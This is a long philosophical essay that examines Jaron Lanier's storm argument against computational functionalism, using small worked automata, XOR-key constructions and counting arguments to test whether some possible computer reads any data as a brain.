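# Whether some possible computer would read any data as a brain, and what that implies about programmers and programs

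## Programs, computers and the view that the right computation makes a mind

Computational functionalism is the view that anything that carries out the right computation has a mind, whatever it is made of. If the view is correct, a brain has experiences because of the pattern of its activity, and silicon chips with the same pattern would have them too. Hilary Putnam gave the view its modern form in the early 1960s and later criticized it.

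In the mid-1990s the computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected to the view that the right computation makes a mind. A program is a string of numbers, and so is any set of measurements. He argued that among all possible computers, at least one would treat the measurements of a rainstorm as a program equivalent to your brain. To judge this objection, we need to distinguish four things that people who argue about minds and machines often call a "program": a text, the machine that reads it, the resulting activity and the record of that activity. We can see the differences in an example small enough to check by hand.

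### A machine with five cells

Five cells in a row each hold a 0 or a 1. At every tick, all the cells update at once. A cell becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they agree. Each end cell has only one neighbour, so the missing one counts as 0. Suppose the row starts as 00100. The second and fourth cells become 1 because each has a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other. The middle cell becomes 0 because both its neighbours are 0. The row is now 01010, and at the next tick it becomes 10001.

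The program is the starting row, 00100. In general a program is a finite string of symbols that a given computer treats as instructions. The computer is the five cells together with the rule and the convention about the edges. It is a machine design, real or merely possible, that fixes what each string of symbols makes it do, and nobody has to build it for the design to be a definite one. The run is a physical process: five lamps switching on and off, say, or a clerk filling in squares with a pencil. The trace is the complete record of the states that the run passes through. For a run of two ticks it is:

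```
00100
01010
10001
```

Anyone can copy those three lines without applying the rule, so possessing a trace is not the same as carrying out a run.

The line between program and computer depends on which machine we treat as fixed. If it is the five cells, their rule is the computer and 00100 is the program, which may seem odd because the rule determines most of what the cells do. If someone imitates the cells on a laptop, they type the rule in as part of the laptop's program, and the computer is then the laptop's design.

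### Object code, finite-state machines and universal machines

If the string stays the same but the rule changes so that a cell becomes 1 whenever at least one neighbour is 1, the row 00100 again gives 01010, but the next row is 10101. The two computers start with the same program, and their rows match after the first tick but differ after the second. Different strings can also produce equivalent traces on different computers. If 0 and 1 swap roles throughout the original machine, including at the edges, the string 11011 produces 10101 and then 01110, which is the original trace with the 0s and 1s exchanged.

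Commercial computers differ in the same way. People write programs in source code, which other software converts to object code, the string of numbers that a particular type of computer runs. Lanier, in *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, points out that each type has its own, incompatible object code. A processor's designers decide what each pattern of bits does. On Intel's x86 processors, the pattern 10010000 is an instruction to do nothing. On the 6502, the chip in the Apple II, it is an instruction to jump to another part of the program or continue, depending on the result of earlier arithmetic. Most object code written for one design crashes on another, but the five-cell machine never crashes, because every row of 0s and 1s is legal for it.

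The five-cell machine is a finite-state machine, meaning it has a fixed, finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state and output for each state and input. It has 32 states, one for each possible row, and takes no input after the start. A laptop is also a finite-state machine, but it has far more states because each extra bit of memory doubles the number.

A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, also has a finite set of internal states, but it works on a paper tape of unlimited length. It looks at one square of the tape at a time and can change the symbol there, move one square along and change its internal state. Turing showed that one such machine can be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other when given a description of it. To imitate the five cells, a universal machine needs the row 00100 on its tape. It also needs the rule that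 defined the five-cell computer, which is now part of a program and is written on the tape as a list: neighbours 00 and 11 give 0, while 01 and 10 give 1. The machine works along the row, looks up each pair of neighbours in the list and writes out the next row.

### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

Turing's work is also the source of a thesis that people constantly cite in arguments about minds, often for conclusions it doesn't support. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached it independently, and a common wording is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an effective method as one that has finitely many exact instructions and reaches its result in finitely many steps if nobody makes a mistake. A person could in principle follow it with paper and pencil, using no insight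 or ingenuity. In 1936 a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate, and the thesis concerns what such a person can calculate by rote. Part of the evidence for it is that Church's and Turing's very different definitions pick out exactly the same functions.

The philosopher John Searle, who opposed computational functionalism, wrote in 1992 that it follows trivially from Church's thesis that a digital computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this inference because Church's and Turing's arguments don't support any conclusion about simulating physical systems. Searle's conclusion would follow from the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, which says that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. Whether that thesis is true depends on the laws of physics, and the encyclopedia treats it as an open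 question.

Logic alone does not settle which computers are possible. If each step of a Turing machine took half as long as the one before, the machine would complete infinitely many steps in twice the time of its first step. It could determine whether any given Turing machine ever halts, which no ordinary Turing machine can do in every case. If no such machine can exist, it is because of physics.

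In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing thesis, and the Church–Turing fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) examined the best-known arguments that the mind is computational because the Church–Turing thesis is true, and judged them unsound. He regards the claim that the mind is computational as an empirical hypothesis that the thesis does not support. His short post *The Church-Turing Fallacy* credits Jack Copeland with naming the mistake.

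Lanier's own essay has a version of the slide. He takes the thesis to limit what any computer built from ordinary materials could do, which is a claim about machines rather than clerks. He adds that if this turned out to be false, his arguments would still hold with some stronger ideal computer in place of the Turing machine. The students who first heard his objection went further, telling him that it did not matter what kind of computer ran their minds because the thesis makes all computers equivalent. But universal machines are equivalent in the sense that they can compute the same functions. Concluding that two machines that compute the same function also have the same experiences requires a further premise, something like computational functionalism.

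### Replacing neurons by chips, and chips by software

The best-known support for that premise is a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces the neurons of a living brain one at a time. Zenon Pylyshyn, Steven Savitt, Tom Cuda and Searle discussed versions of it, and the philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful one.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a system's functional organization by the number of components, the number of possible states for each, and the dependencies that determine each component's next state and the system's outputs from the previous states of all the components and any input. The definition doesn't specify what the components are made of, so five people in chairs could share the five-cell row's organization by raising and lowering their hands according to the neighbour rule. Chalmers defends the principle of organizational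 invariance, which holds that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has the same kind of experiences. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and he expects the level of neurons to suffice for a brain. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since otherwise your functional duplicate would share your waking experiences while asleep.

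Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon duplicate of your brain, organized exactly as yours is, would experience nothing. We can then imagine a series of cases between you and the duplicate. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. It has tiny transducers that turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and it sends out whatever the neuron would have sent. When a neighbouring neuron is also replaced, the two chips can communicate directly, without transducers between them. By the last case, no neurons remain. The body stays connected and behaviour stays the same throughout the series.

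If experience stops abruptly somewhere along the series, replacing a single neuron can extinguish all of it, and swapping the neuron back restores it. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because it would need a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature unlike any other known. If experience fades instead, someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, watches a basketball game and exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing a tepid pink. Joe is rational, attentive and conscious, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers thinks this implausible too, and concludes that experience probably does not disappear. He makes a companion argument against the possibility that the chips change experience rather than remove it.

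Chalmers does not offer this argument as proof. An opponent can deny the principle and accept Joe without contradiction, but doing so makes the opponent's view less plausible. How much less depends on how far one trusts a generalization from familiar cases. As Chalmers says, conscious beings who are neither distracted nor irrational usually judge their own experiences correctly. But every being anyone has checked had its original neurons, and whether the neurons matter is the point in dispute.

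A further version of the thought experiment replaces neurons with software. Lanier describes it on his opponents' behalf in *Mindless Thought Experiments*. A radio transceiver takes the place of each neuron and links to a nearby computer that simulates that neuron. Once enough neurons have been replaced, the simulations exchange signals inside the computer and the radios become unnecessary. In *Jaron's World*, a later magazine column, Lanier names Daniel Dennett as the master teller of this story. He also writes that there are between 100 and 200 billion neurons to replace, and that each artificial neuron would have to engage about 7,000 synapses on average. Nobody is proposing the operation, since it would take a few thousand years even at one neuron a second.

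The step from chips to software needs more justification than it seems to. With chips, every neuron has a physical successor that acts on its neighbours as the neuron did. With software, a single processor may update the simulated neurons one at a time, with their states stored in memory as numbers. Lanier has his opponents ignore this difference on the grounds that the computer is also made of matter and is "performing the same computation". That is a good reason for someone who already thinks computation is what counts, but someone whom Chalmers has persuaded about causal organization still has to ask whether a running simulation has the required parts and dependencies. The answer depends on the conditions for implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation that it really carries out. People take this relation for granted when they class calculators as computing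 and, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), "rocks and raindrops" as not. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, takes seriously the idea that brains literally compute, but warns that without empirical criteria for what makes a physical system a computer, computation remains a matter of perspective.

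### Two premises a critic can refuse

The argument that a program could have a mind because a brain does assumes that the brain's relevant workings are computable and that computing them is sufficient for experience.

The replacement story doesn't help show that the brain is computable, because it starts with the assumption that a chip does exactly what a neuron does. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that any ordinary computer could match the brain. A less exotic worry is that quantities in the brain may vary continuously and take values that a Turing machine cannot represent exactly, since it can only handle computable numbers. This would be a serious problem if arbitrarily small differences affected experience, but an approximation might be enough if experience depends only on a level of detail fine enough to determine behaviour.

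The failure of a particular simulation method is only weak evidence about whether a computer could simulate all of physics. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, Aaronson discusses a difficulty physicists have in simulating certain particles. He distinguishes whether known methods can simulate known physics from whether a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. The second question stays open even if today's methods fail. A separate doubt concerns materials. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is compatible with all conscious systems being made of neurons and similar cells, because the laws of nature may allow nothing else to have the right organization. One can therefore accept the principle and still doubt that silicon could ever meet its conditions.

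Computability still seems the safer of the two premises, and most of the philosophical resistance has been to sufficiency. Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to reproduce the functional organization of a brain, and thought it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. Searle said much the same about water pipes. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, and they do. His reply weakens the appeal to intuition but gives no reason to think the water pipes have a mind. Some supporters of the computational theory also consider the question open. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo and Piccinini, 2023) defends the theory but lists consciousness among the things it still has to be made compatible with.

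The essay *Is the mind a program?* distinguishes "theoretical" computational functionalism, which holds that an arbitrarily faithful simulation of a brain would be conscious, from a "practical" version. The practical version claims that a coarser simulation would have the same experience as the brain while running at the brain's speed on a classical computer small enough to fit on the Earth's surface. Someone might reject the practical claim because brains are too intricate for any such machine, yet still hold the theoretical one. They would still have to answer an argument about every possible computer, however large or slow. Lanier made such an argument when he granted his opponents both computability and sufficiency, then looked for the brain's program in the weather.

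## Lanier's search for a computer that reads a storm as a brain

Lanier told this story at least three times, with a different storm each time. All three versions begin where the replacement story ends, with your mind running as software. The meteor shower is in *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, his contribution to a 1995 symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The rainstorm is in *Mindless Thought Experiments*, and the hailstorm is in his June 2006 *Jaron's World* column for *Discover* magazine. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. Lanier jokingly applies the word to philosophers who see no problem of experience and to the Dartmouth students he tried the argument on.

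### Meteors, rain and hail

In the meteor version, somebody records the trajectories of the meteors in a shower as numbers. With "massive quantities of computation and luck", they construct a computer that happens to read those numbers as a program equivalent to your brain. Lanier thinks many computers could run the same numbers, each as a different program. One might do your taxes and another calculate racetrack odds. Others might read the numbers as other people's brains, which would give the shower "a very rich inner life".

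An easy way to get such a computer is to give it a lookup table, a stored list that pairs the meteor data with the object code for your brain. Lanier mentions this in a footnote and agrees that it feels like cheating. He wants a computer with no information about your brain built in, so he proposes going through the possible finite-state machines until one works. He compares this search to cracking an enormous cryptographic code, which is impractical but possible in theory.

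In the rain version, a sensor reads the position of every raindrop, and the searcher tries every possible computer "up to a certain very large size". Lanier says this can work because your brain is finite and so is the list of computers of any given size. The five-cell machine, for example, has 32 states and no input, so a design for a machine of that size just specifies which state follows each of the 32. There are 32³² such designs, or about 10⁴⁸. The number would be vastly larger for machines big enough to run a brain, but still finite, so the search would eventually end. It could end without a match, though, and Lanier needs some further reason to think it wouldn't.

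In *Discover*, Lanier describes the search as a shopping trip. Flying laser scanners measure the trajectories of all the hailstones in a storm, and you take the data to the Ultimate Computer Store. It stocks every possible computer with fewer than some very large number of logic gates, the small circuits that combine bits. You try the data on each computer and put it in your cart if it runs for a reasonable time without crashing. You end up with a few million word processors, some video games and some tax software, all from the same data. Then you compare the computer that is running the copy of your brain with everything in the cart until you find one that is equivalent.

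In the rain essay, Lanier doesn't explain how the searcher would recognize a match. In the café comparison, he says you can use whatever method satisfied you that the software neurons were good enough. He concedes more than he has to when he adds that "for mathematical reasons" nobody can be absolutely sure what a big program does or whether it will crash. The best-known results of that kind are about machines with unlimited memory, but every machine in the store has a limited number of gates and so a limited number of states. Without new input, such a machine must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, and a customer with unlimited time could watch until it did. It's still fair for Lanier to fall back on the earlier method, because someone who accepted an approximate match for the neurons can't demand a perfect one for the hail.

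### From a still storm to a swarm of asteroids

Lanier has his opponents raise the natural objection that a storm isn't running anything and that the raindrops are "just sitting there as a passive program". He answers by changing what he measures.

In the meteor essay, Lanier also considers the objection that the meteors would soon drift out of the pattern, and that the "brain" would have no functional relationship with anything outside the shower. He answers that with more measurements and an even harder search, you might find a computer that reads the data as your brain together with its surroundings, including other people's brains, for a whole lifetime.

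The data would still be only a program, so Lanier looks for the computer in the storm as well. In the rain version, you measure a larger storm and search for a new computer that reads it as both the computer you found before and your brain. In the meteor version, someone has actually built the computer, which Lanier calls Ralph. When Ralph runs the meteor data, it simulates a copy of itself, called Fred, along with all the brains and their environment. Lanier leaves Fred incomplete, with no further copy inside, to avoid an endless series of computers inside computers.

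Lanier says Ralph and Fred are "equally prime suspects" for being the real computer. They might last only a fraction of a second, but he thinks a Macintosh seems more legitimate to us partly because it works on a human timescale. He compares this to a yard full of trains moving at very different speeds, where you can clearly see only the ones that keep pace with you. He calls trusting Ralph more than Fred because a person built Ralph vitalism, the belief that some things have a special essence that others lack.

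Lanier has a good point about timescales, since lasting only a moment seems a poor reason to deny that something computes. His next argument is weaker. He observes that switching Ralph off doesn't affect the meteors, and suggests that the program should therefore exist equally well if its computer is merely hypothetical. The program does survive when Ralph is switched off, but it stops running. Fred stops too, because Fred is only something that Ralph is doing. Fred therefore depends on Ralph but not the reverse, which is a reason to favour Ralph regardless of who built what.

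In the rain essay, Lanier anticipates a similar complaint, that the drops are only equivalent to "a computer that is never turned on". He brings in a better sensor, which records how all the drops move over time, and now looks for a computer that treats those readings as your brain changing over time. He concludes that the rainstorm computer is now on. It won't last forever, but no computer does, and he imagines a civilization rising and falling before the water reaches the ground.

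This step changes the computer as well as the sensor. Until now the numbers were a program that a computer ran. Now they are a record of the storm, and the "computer" pairs states of the storm with states of your brain. It is a mapping, a rule that assigns physical states to the states of a computation, and it doesn't have to work out what happens next. Lanier calls both a "computer", which makes the change easy to miss.

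Lanier makes his last change to answer the objection that raindrops, unlike neurons, don't influence each other. He replaces the rain with a swarm of asteroids, which pull on each other through gravity, and says that their interactions now perform the computation of your mind. He concludes that your brain is running everywhere at once, even in birth-rate statistics and "the dimples of gummy bears".

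Asteroids do influence one another through gravity, but probably not in the right way. Functional organization, in Chalmers's sense, includes which components depend on which. Every asteroid pulls on every other asteroid all the time, while a neuron sends signals only to particular neighbours. Lanier says he can always find something whose parts are related to one another as your neurons are. If he could, a functionalist would have to take it seriously, but a search that only matches recorded motions doesn't test for those relations.

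In a footnote to the meteor essay, Lanier reports the objection that a real computer can run without needing advance information about what it will do, while his constructed computers need it. He replies that this credits deterministic machines with "a mystical kind of free will". A better version of the objection, which doesn't rely on free will, is that a deterministic computer has a rule even for states it never enters. If the five-cell machine had started at 00110, for example, its next row would have been 01111. We can't tell from a match with one recorded storm what the supposed brain would have done if a single asteroid had started somewhere else.

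### The argument in steps

Lanier never numbers his premises. One reasonable way to do it is:

1. If computational functionalism is true, anything that carries out a computation equivalent to your brain's has experiences like yours.
2. Some finite program is equivalent to your brain.
3. For any large enough set of measurements, some possible computer treats them as such a program, or treats their changes as your brain's activity over time.
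4. If such a computer is possible, the thing that was measured carries out the computation.
5. So if computational functionalism is true, storms and almost everything else have experiences like yours.
6. Storms and almost everything else do not have experiences like yours.
7. So computational functionalism is false.

Lanier's opponents already accept the first two premises. The third is a claim about which computers are possible, and most of the argument's problems are in the fourth. The fourth premise looks false for a snapshot. If you write 00100 on paper, the design of the five-cell machine treats it as a program, but the digits on the paper don't then change to 01010. When Ralph runs the meteor data, Ralph goes through the right steps, rather than the data. The premise is more plausible for recorded motions, because a storm does pass through a series of states. Whether that is enough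 depends on what implementation requires beyond a mapping.

### What Lanier concludes

Lanier calls the series a reductio ad absurdum, and the numbered version gives the strong conclusion that functionalism is absurd because it would put minds everywhere. A functionalist could accept step 5 and deny step 6. Lanier says a few do, and calls this "the least elegant position ever taken on any subject" in the history of science. An inelegant position need not be contradictory, but if every storm has experiences like yours, having a brain no longer explains why you have them.

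Lanier particularly objects to how many minds would exist if computation produced consciousness. If your brain is conscious because of what it computes, he argues, then so is the larger system made up of your brain and the plate of pasta you are eating. He makes this argument against Chalmers, who he says believes that everything computes at least a little and is conscious to some degree. Any boundary around a computer would then be arbitrary, and each person would be surrounded by an unlimited number of slightly different minds. The argument doesn't depend on the storm, and Lanier used the pasta example without it when he and Aleksander took opposite sides in *Times Higher Education* on whether computers can be conscious.

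At the end of the rain argument, Lanier claims only to have shown that "there is a real problem", not to know where consciousness is. He says the meaningful result is that defenders of machine consciousness, who usually think he goes too far at some stage, disagree widely about which one. Their disagreement is some evidence that they had no agreed account of implementation, but it is weak evidence against functionalism, because an argument with several bad steps would also draw different objections from different people.

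In *Discover*, Lanier draws a third conclusion, that neither reasoning nor experiment can settle core beliefs about consciousness. He argues that anyone designing an experiment would have to choose arbitrarily whether to study a desktop computer, some brain tissue or a hailstorm. But the choice is arbitrary only if there is no good reason to treat the hailstorm differently, and his opponents have proposed several reasons.

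### Does it do anything, and is it the smallest?

Some opponents say that an asteroid swarm doesn't do anything, while a mind acts in the world in ways we can understand. Lanier answers that to the right alien, people might seem to do nothing and asteroids might seem to act consciously. An intelligent bacterium might never notice that a person is a single thing, and might see people as slow storms moving into its environment. He concludes that a test based on what looks like action to humans gives humans an even more special status.

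This answer works well against anyone who relies on appearances, but less well against someone who means that a mind responds to what happens to it. Your hand jerks away from a hot stove whether or not a bacterium notices. Many functionalists, though, can't use the objection in either form. The more committed people in Lanier's meteor essay are happy to imagine living entirely as software, meeting only other software minds in surroundings that are also software. If they grant minds to a sealed simulation, they can't rule out a storm on the grounds that it has no effect on the world outside.

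Other opponents propose that only "the minimum physical system isomorphic to a conscious algorithm" is conscious, where "isomorphic" means having a matching structure. This seems to rule out the pasta. Lanier replies that such rules are so strict that the brain fails them too, because it is almost certainly not the minimum system that matches its own thought processes.

Whether he is right depends on what "minimum" means. If it means the smallest system that could possibly do the job, the brain very likely fails, since something more compact could presumably do it. A more careful rule would require only that removing any part of the system would spoil the match. Because brains have spare capacity, the whole brain would fail this too, but some portion of it would pass, which a functionalist can accept. However, if a brain can do without any one of many neurons, there is more than one way to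 trim it to a system that passes, and Lanier's swarm of overlapping minds comes back. The rule also doesn't exclude the storm, because we could trim the storm to the drops that the mapping uses.

In another footnote, Lanier considers a more promising reply, which he describes as changing the rules of the game. It defines a computer as the finite-state machine that best or most efficiently explains how some chosen piece of the universe behaves. Aliens examining a Macintosh would then interpret it roughly as we do, and ordinary meteorology would presumably explain the storm better than treating it as a brain would. Lanier objects that somebody still has to choose the piece, and that finding the best machine means comparing all the machines that can be found in nature, which turns a large finite search into an unbounded one. The first objection is a real difficulty, but the second shows only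 that the best explanation may be impossible to find, and there could still be one.

### Kurzweil's and Dennett's responses

In *One Half of an Argument*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) responds at length to *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay that Lanier published on the website Edge. He doesn't address this argument or mention a storm, and he spends most of the response on software and the pace of technological progress. He partly agrees with Lanier about consciousness, saying that no device could definitively detect subjective experience unless it had philosophical assumptions built into it. Lanier later drew a similar conclusion from the hail.

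Kurzweil comes closest to addressing the storm with a version of the replacement story. He says that computers can already emulate a neuron, or even a substantial cluster of neurons, and asks where on "that slippery slope" Lanier can find a stable footing. But Lanier starts the storm argument at the bottom of the slope. He grants that the software has your mind and asks his opponents where they would stop. Kurzweil also accuses Lanier of simply assuming, like Searle, that a computer can't be conscious, but the storm argument begins by granting the opposite.

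Lanier is the source for Dennett's disagreement about the storm. In *Discover*, he reports that the two argued about the idea over the years, and that Dennett still thought Lanier was wrong and that consciousness was an illusion. Lanier paraphrases their debates more fully on Edge, where Dennett says that the illusion arises because one part of a machine needs to model the rest. Lanier's answer was that an illusion is itself an experience. He doesn't say in either account at which stage of the series Dennett would have stopped.

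*The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (Dennett, 1995) appeared in the same journal issue as Lanier's paper and bears on his argument, though Dennett was replying to other philosophers. He argues that consciousness is "a huge complex of many different informational capacities" and not a separate thing that one could remove while leaving the capacities in place. He compares this to removing someone's health while every part of their body still works properly. If he is right, we should ask whether a storm has capacities such as learning and reflecting on its own states. Matching a record of its motions to your brain seems a doubtful way to show that it does.

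Dennett comes closer to Lanier's starting point in a later interview, *The Computational Perspective* (2001). He says that you can feed any sequence of bits to your laptop as a program, but that it will almost certainly crash unless somebody designed it for that laptop. He still thinks it useful to count every sequence of instructions as an algorithm, because a sequence that is nonsense to one person may be useful to another. Lanier could agree with all of this, since he keeps the sequence fixed and varies the computer that reads it.

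Dennett also says that almost any process can be interpreted computationally, but that if everything counts as computational, the idea "loses its sense". He doesn't want a strict definition either. He suggests ignoring the issue, as we can ignore whether viruses are really alive, and asking which way of looking at things is most fruitful. This is sensible advice for a scientist choosing a method, but much less help to someone who thinks that carrying out the right computation is what gives a thing a mind, because they need a true answer about whether the storm is carrying it out.

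## Whether such a computer must exist

Lanier's finite list of computers is not enough to support his third premise, that some possible computer reads the storm as your brain. But if your brain has an equivalent program, the premise is true and can be proved in a few lines. The computer exists in the sense that a number does, and whether that kind of existence could give anyone experiences is a separate question.

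### Making the computer to order

Write the storm's measurements as a string of bits, s, and the program for your brain as another string of the same length, p. Compare them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Engineers call this operation "exclusive or", or XOR, and the result will serve as a key. With eight bits standing in for a brain, it looks like this:

```
s              01101001
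p              11000110
key = s XOR p  10101111
```

Combining s with the key gives p, because the key has a 1 wherever a bit of s needs to change. To build the new computer, we start with a universal machine that runs p as your brain's program, and add a first step that combines the first bits of any input with the key. When the new computer receives 01101001, it converts the string to 11000110 and runs that. In hardware, the extra step needs one inverter, a gate that swaps 0 and 1, for each 1 in the key, so this key needs six.

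The construction works for strings of any length. If the storm gives us too many bits, we can pad the program with bits that the machine never reads, and if it gives us too few, we can measure more drops. Other keys turn the same storm into other programs, so Lanier was right that the same data could also be read as a program that does your taxes. For example, the 256 possible eight-bit keys turn 01101001 into each of the 256 eight-bit strings exactly once.

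Lanier felt that a computer with a lookup table for the storm would be cheating. The computer with a key seems less like cheating because it is still universal. To run any other program on it, you first combine that program with the key, then feed in the result. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme. This machine only has an odd one. But the key is as long as the program, and we had to know the program to make the key. This will matter when we ask where the information about your brain comes from.

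Some real computers work in much the same way. Instruction set randomization is a defence against attackers who insert their own code into a running program. The computer stores its instructions in scrambled form and unscrambles each one with a secret key just before running it. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't scramble the inserted code correctly, so, as *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems* (2015) explains, the computer either crashes or runs instructions the attacker didn't intend. *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption* (2017) describes a version whose key is a one-time pad, a random string as long as the text it scrambles. The key in our example does the same job, except that we chose it to give a particular result.

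Engineers can also change what a chip's instructions do. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) reports a trial that did this on x86 processors using microcode, the layer inside a processor that defines its instructions. The researchers could assign any of six operations, such as addition or a left shift, to any instruction of a suitable form. Across five examples, the code ran about 2.5 times slower on average than normal.

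A match is even easier to find for a record of the storm's motions than for a snapshot. We pair the first reading with your brain's first state, the second reading with its second state, and so on. This mapping is consistent as long as no reading occurs twice.

### Searching every machine up to a given size

Lanier defines his search as one through finite-state machines, which are easy to count. The rule of a machine with n states and k input symbols is a table of nk entries, one for each combination of state and input symbol. Each entry specifies one of n next states and one of m output symbols, which gives nm possibilities. There are therefore (nm)ⁿᵏ machines.

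There are 4⁴, or 256, possible machines with two states, two input symbols and two output symbols. With three states there are 6⁶, or 46,656. Maeno, Tsujimoto and Yura (2024), in *Solitons in 3-State Mealy Automata*, used a computer to search both sets for machines that behave like a system of balls moving between boxes. With ten states there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, and a computer that checked a billion machines a second would need more than three billion years to check them all.

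The formula counts some machines more than once, because renaming the states gives a different table for the same machine. Maeno and colleagues narrowed the three-state list to 42 machines with the properties they wanted and no redundant states, which fell into only seven types once they ignored the state names. But removing duplicates doesn't make a brain-sized search feasible. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) considers searching all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits for a proof of some mathematical statement. We know how to do this, but the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer could finish. He argues that gaps this large are differences in kind as well as in degree.

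Lanier can accept this, since he says the search is impractical and he only needs the computer to exist. His problem is that somebody could finish the search and find no such computer.

### When the list is too short

Suppose we want a small machine that reads 01101001 one bit at a time and writes 11000110, so that an ordinary computer can run the result. There are four machines with a single state. One always writes 0, one always writes 1, one copies its input and one swaps 0s and 1s. None of them writes 11000110.

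None of the 256 two-state machines does either. The input is 0 at steps one, four, six and seven, and the machine has to write 0 at step four and 1 at the others. It must therefore be in one state, say A, at steps one, six and seven, and in the other state at step four. Since it reads 0 in A at step six and is still in A at step seven, reading 0 in A must leave it in A. So it is also in A at steps two and eight. It reads 1 at both steps but has to write 1 at step two and 0 at step eight, which is impossible.

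With three states it can be done. This machine starts in state A:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go to B | write 0, go to C |
| B | write 1, go to A | write 1, go to A |
| C | write 0, stay in C | write 0, go to A |

A search limited to two states would exhaust a finite list and fail, while a limit of three would be enough. Whether the search succeeds therefore depends on how large Lanier's "certain very large size" is.

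We can work out a sufficient size from the key. A universal machine has unlimited memory, so it isn't a finite-state machine and isn't on Lanier's list. But we can use a version with only as much memory as your brain's program needs. If the limit on logic gates allows for this version plus one inverter per bit of the program, Lanier's Ultimate Computer Store must stock the computer he wants. He was right about what a large enough store would contain, but this follows from the construction, not from the stock being finite.

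### How many programs one storm can be

If the limit on description length is lower, most programs are not among the possible readings of a given storm. There are fewer than 2ᵇ strings shorter than b bits (one of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on), so fewer than 2ᵇ machines have descriptions that short. Each machine reads the storm in only one way, so together they give it fewer than 2ᵇ readings. If b is 900, those readings include at most about one in 10³⁰ of all the 1,000-bit programs.

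Bédard (2025) uses the same count in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* to show that most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. For more than three-quarters of the strings of any given length, the shortest description is at most two bits shorter than the string. The count still applies when the describer has other data to use. A storm could happen to resemble your brain's program, but it would not help to describe most programs.

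To get around the limit, someone could always invent a description language in which the wanted computer has a very short name. *LT^2C^2* (2013) similarly notes that for any given string, some machine makes it as simple as a string can be. However, a new language has no more short names than the old one, so giving one to this computer means taking it from another.

It is hard to say how long the description would have to be for a real brain. In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, Leuenberger (2017) cites an estimate that the brain's memory capacity is at least in the petabyte range, and a petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. He expects a randomly assembled human mental state to need a description of roughly that length. The number of possible descriptions of that length has more than two quadrillion digits.

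Leuenberger thinks that the state of a person who really lived has a far shorter description. A program would generate the whole history of the universe from the laws of physics, and further instructions would locate that person in it. This assumes determinism, as he says, and also that the universe has a short description. If he is right, a list with a much lower limit on description length might include a computer that reads the storm as you. That wouldn't help a customer at Lanier's store, because the store limits the number of gates, and a design with a short description can still need a gigantic machine. Leuenberger accepts that the history of the universe wouldn't fit in any real computer's memory.

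The bound also becomes looser if many programs are equivalent to your brain. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 bits don't affect what the program does. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ equivalent programs, and if about 2⁹⁰⁰ readings were distributed at random among all the 1,000-bit strings, we would expect roughly one to be one of these programs. But a program with 100 unused bits is effectively a 900-bit program, so this is the same point as before, that a shorter program is easier to reach.

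Bédard proves a general result of this kind, the coding theorem, for programs that mark their own end. If 2¹⁰⁰ such programs of 1,000 bits all print a particular string, some program of 900 bits, give or take a constant that doesn't depend on the string, prints it too. The theorem applies to your brain if a program must produce exactly the same trace to count as equivalent. If small differences in the trace don't matter, more programs qualify, and the theorem doesn't directly limit how many.

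### Recognizing a match

Someone who tries every possible key on a message encrypted with a one-time pad will produce every possible message of that length, and must then recognize the right one. The searcher in the computer store must likewise recognize the right computer.

You can always determine whether two finite-state machines are equivalent. You start them together, give them the same inputs, and track which pair of states they are in, trying every possible input symbol from each pair you reach. The machines are equivalent exactly when you run out of new pairs without seeing their outputs differ. A three-state machine and a five-state machine have only 15 pairs of states, so comparing them is quick.

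Equivalent machines don't have to look alike. *Aspects of enumeration and generation with a string automata representation* (2009) distinguishes equivalent machines from isomorphic ones, which differ only in the names of their states. Maeno and colleagues found three two-state machines that copy their input, which a one-state machine can also do. Another way to test for equivalence is to reduce each machine to the fewest states it can have and compare the results. *Asymptotic enumeration of Minimal Automata* (2011) cites an algorithm that does this in about n log n steps for a machine with n states. That is fast for ordinary machines but useless in practice for a brain, because the number of states doubles with every bit of memory.

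No method can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it is equivalent to your brain's program. If one could, you could use it to find out whether any other program halts. You would write a new program that runs the other program, discards its result, and then runs your brain's program. The new program would be equivalent to your brain's exactly when the other program halted, so you could tell whether any given program halts, which is known to be impossible.

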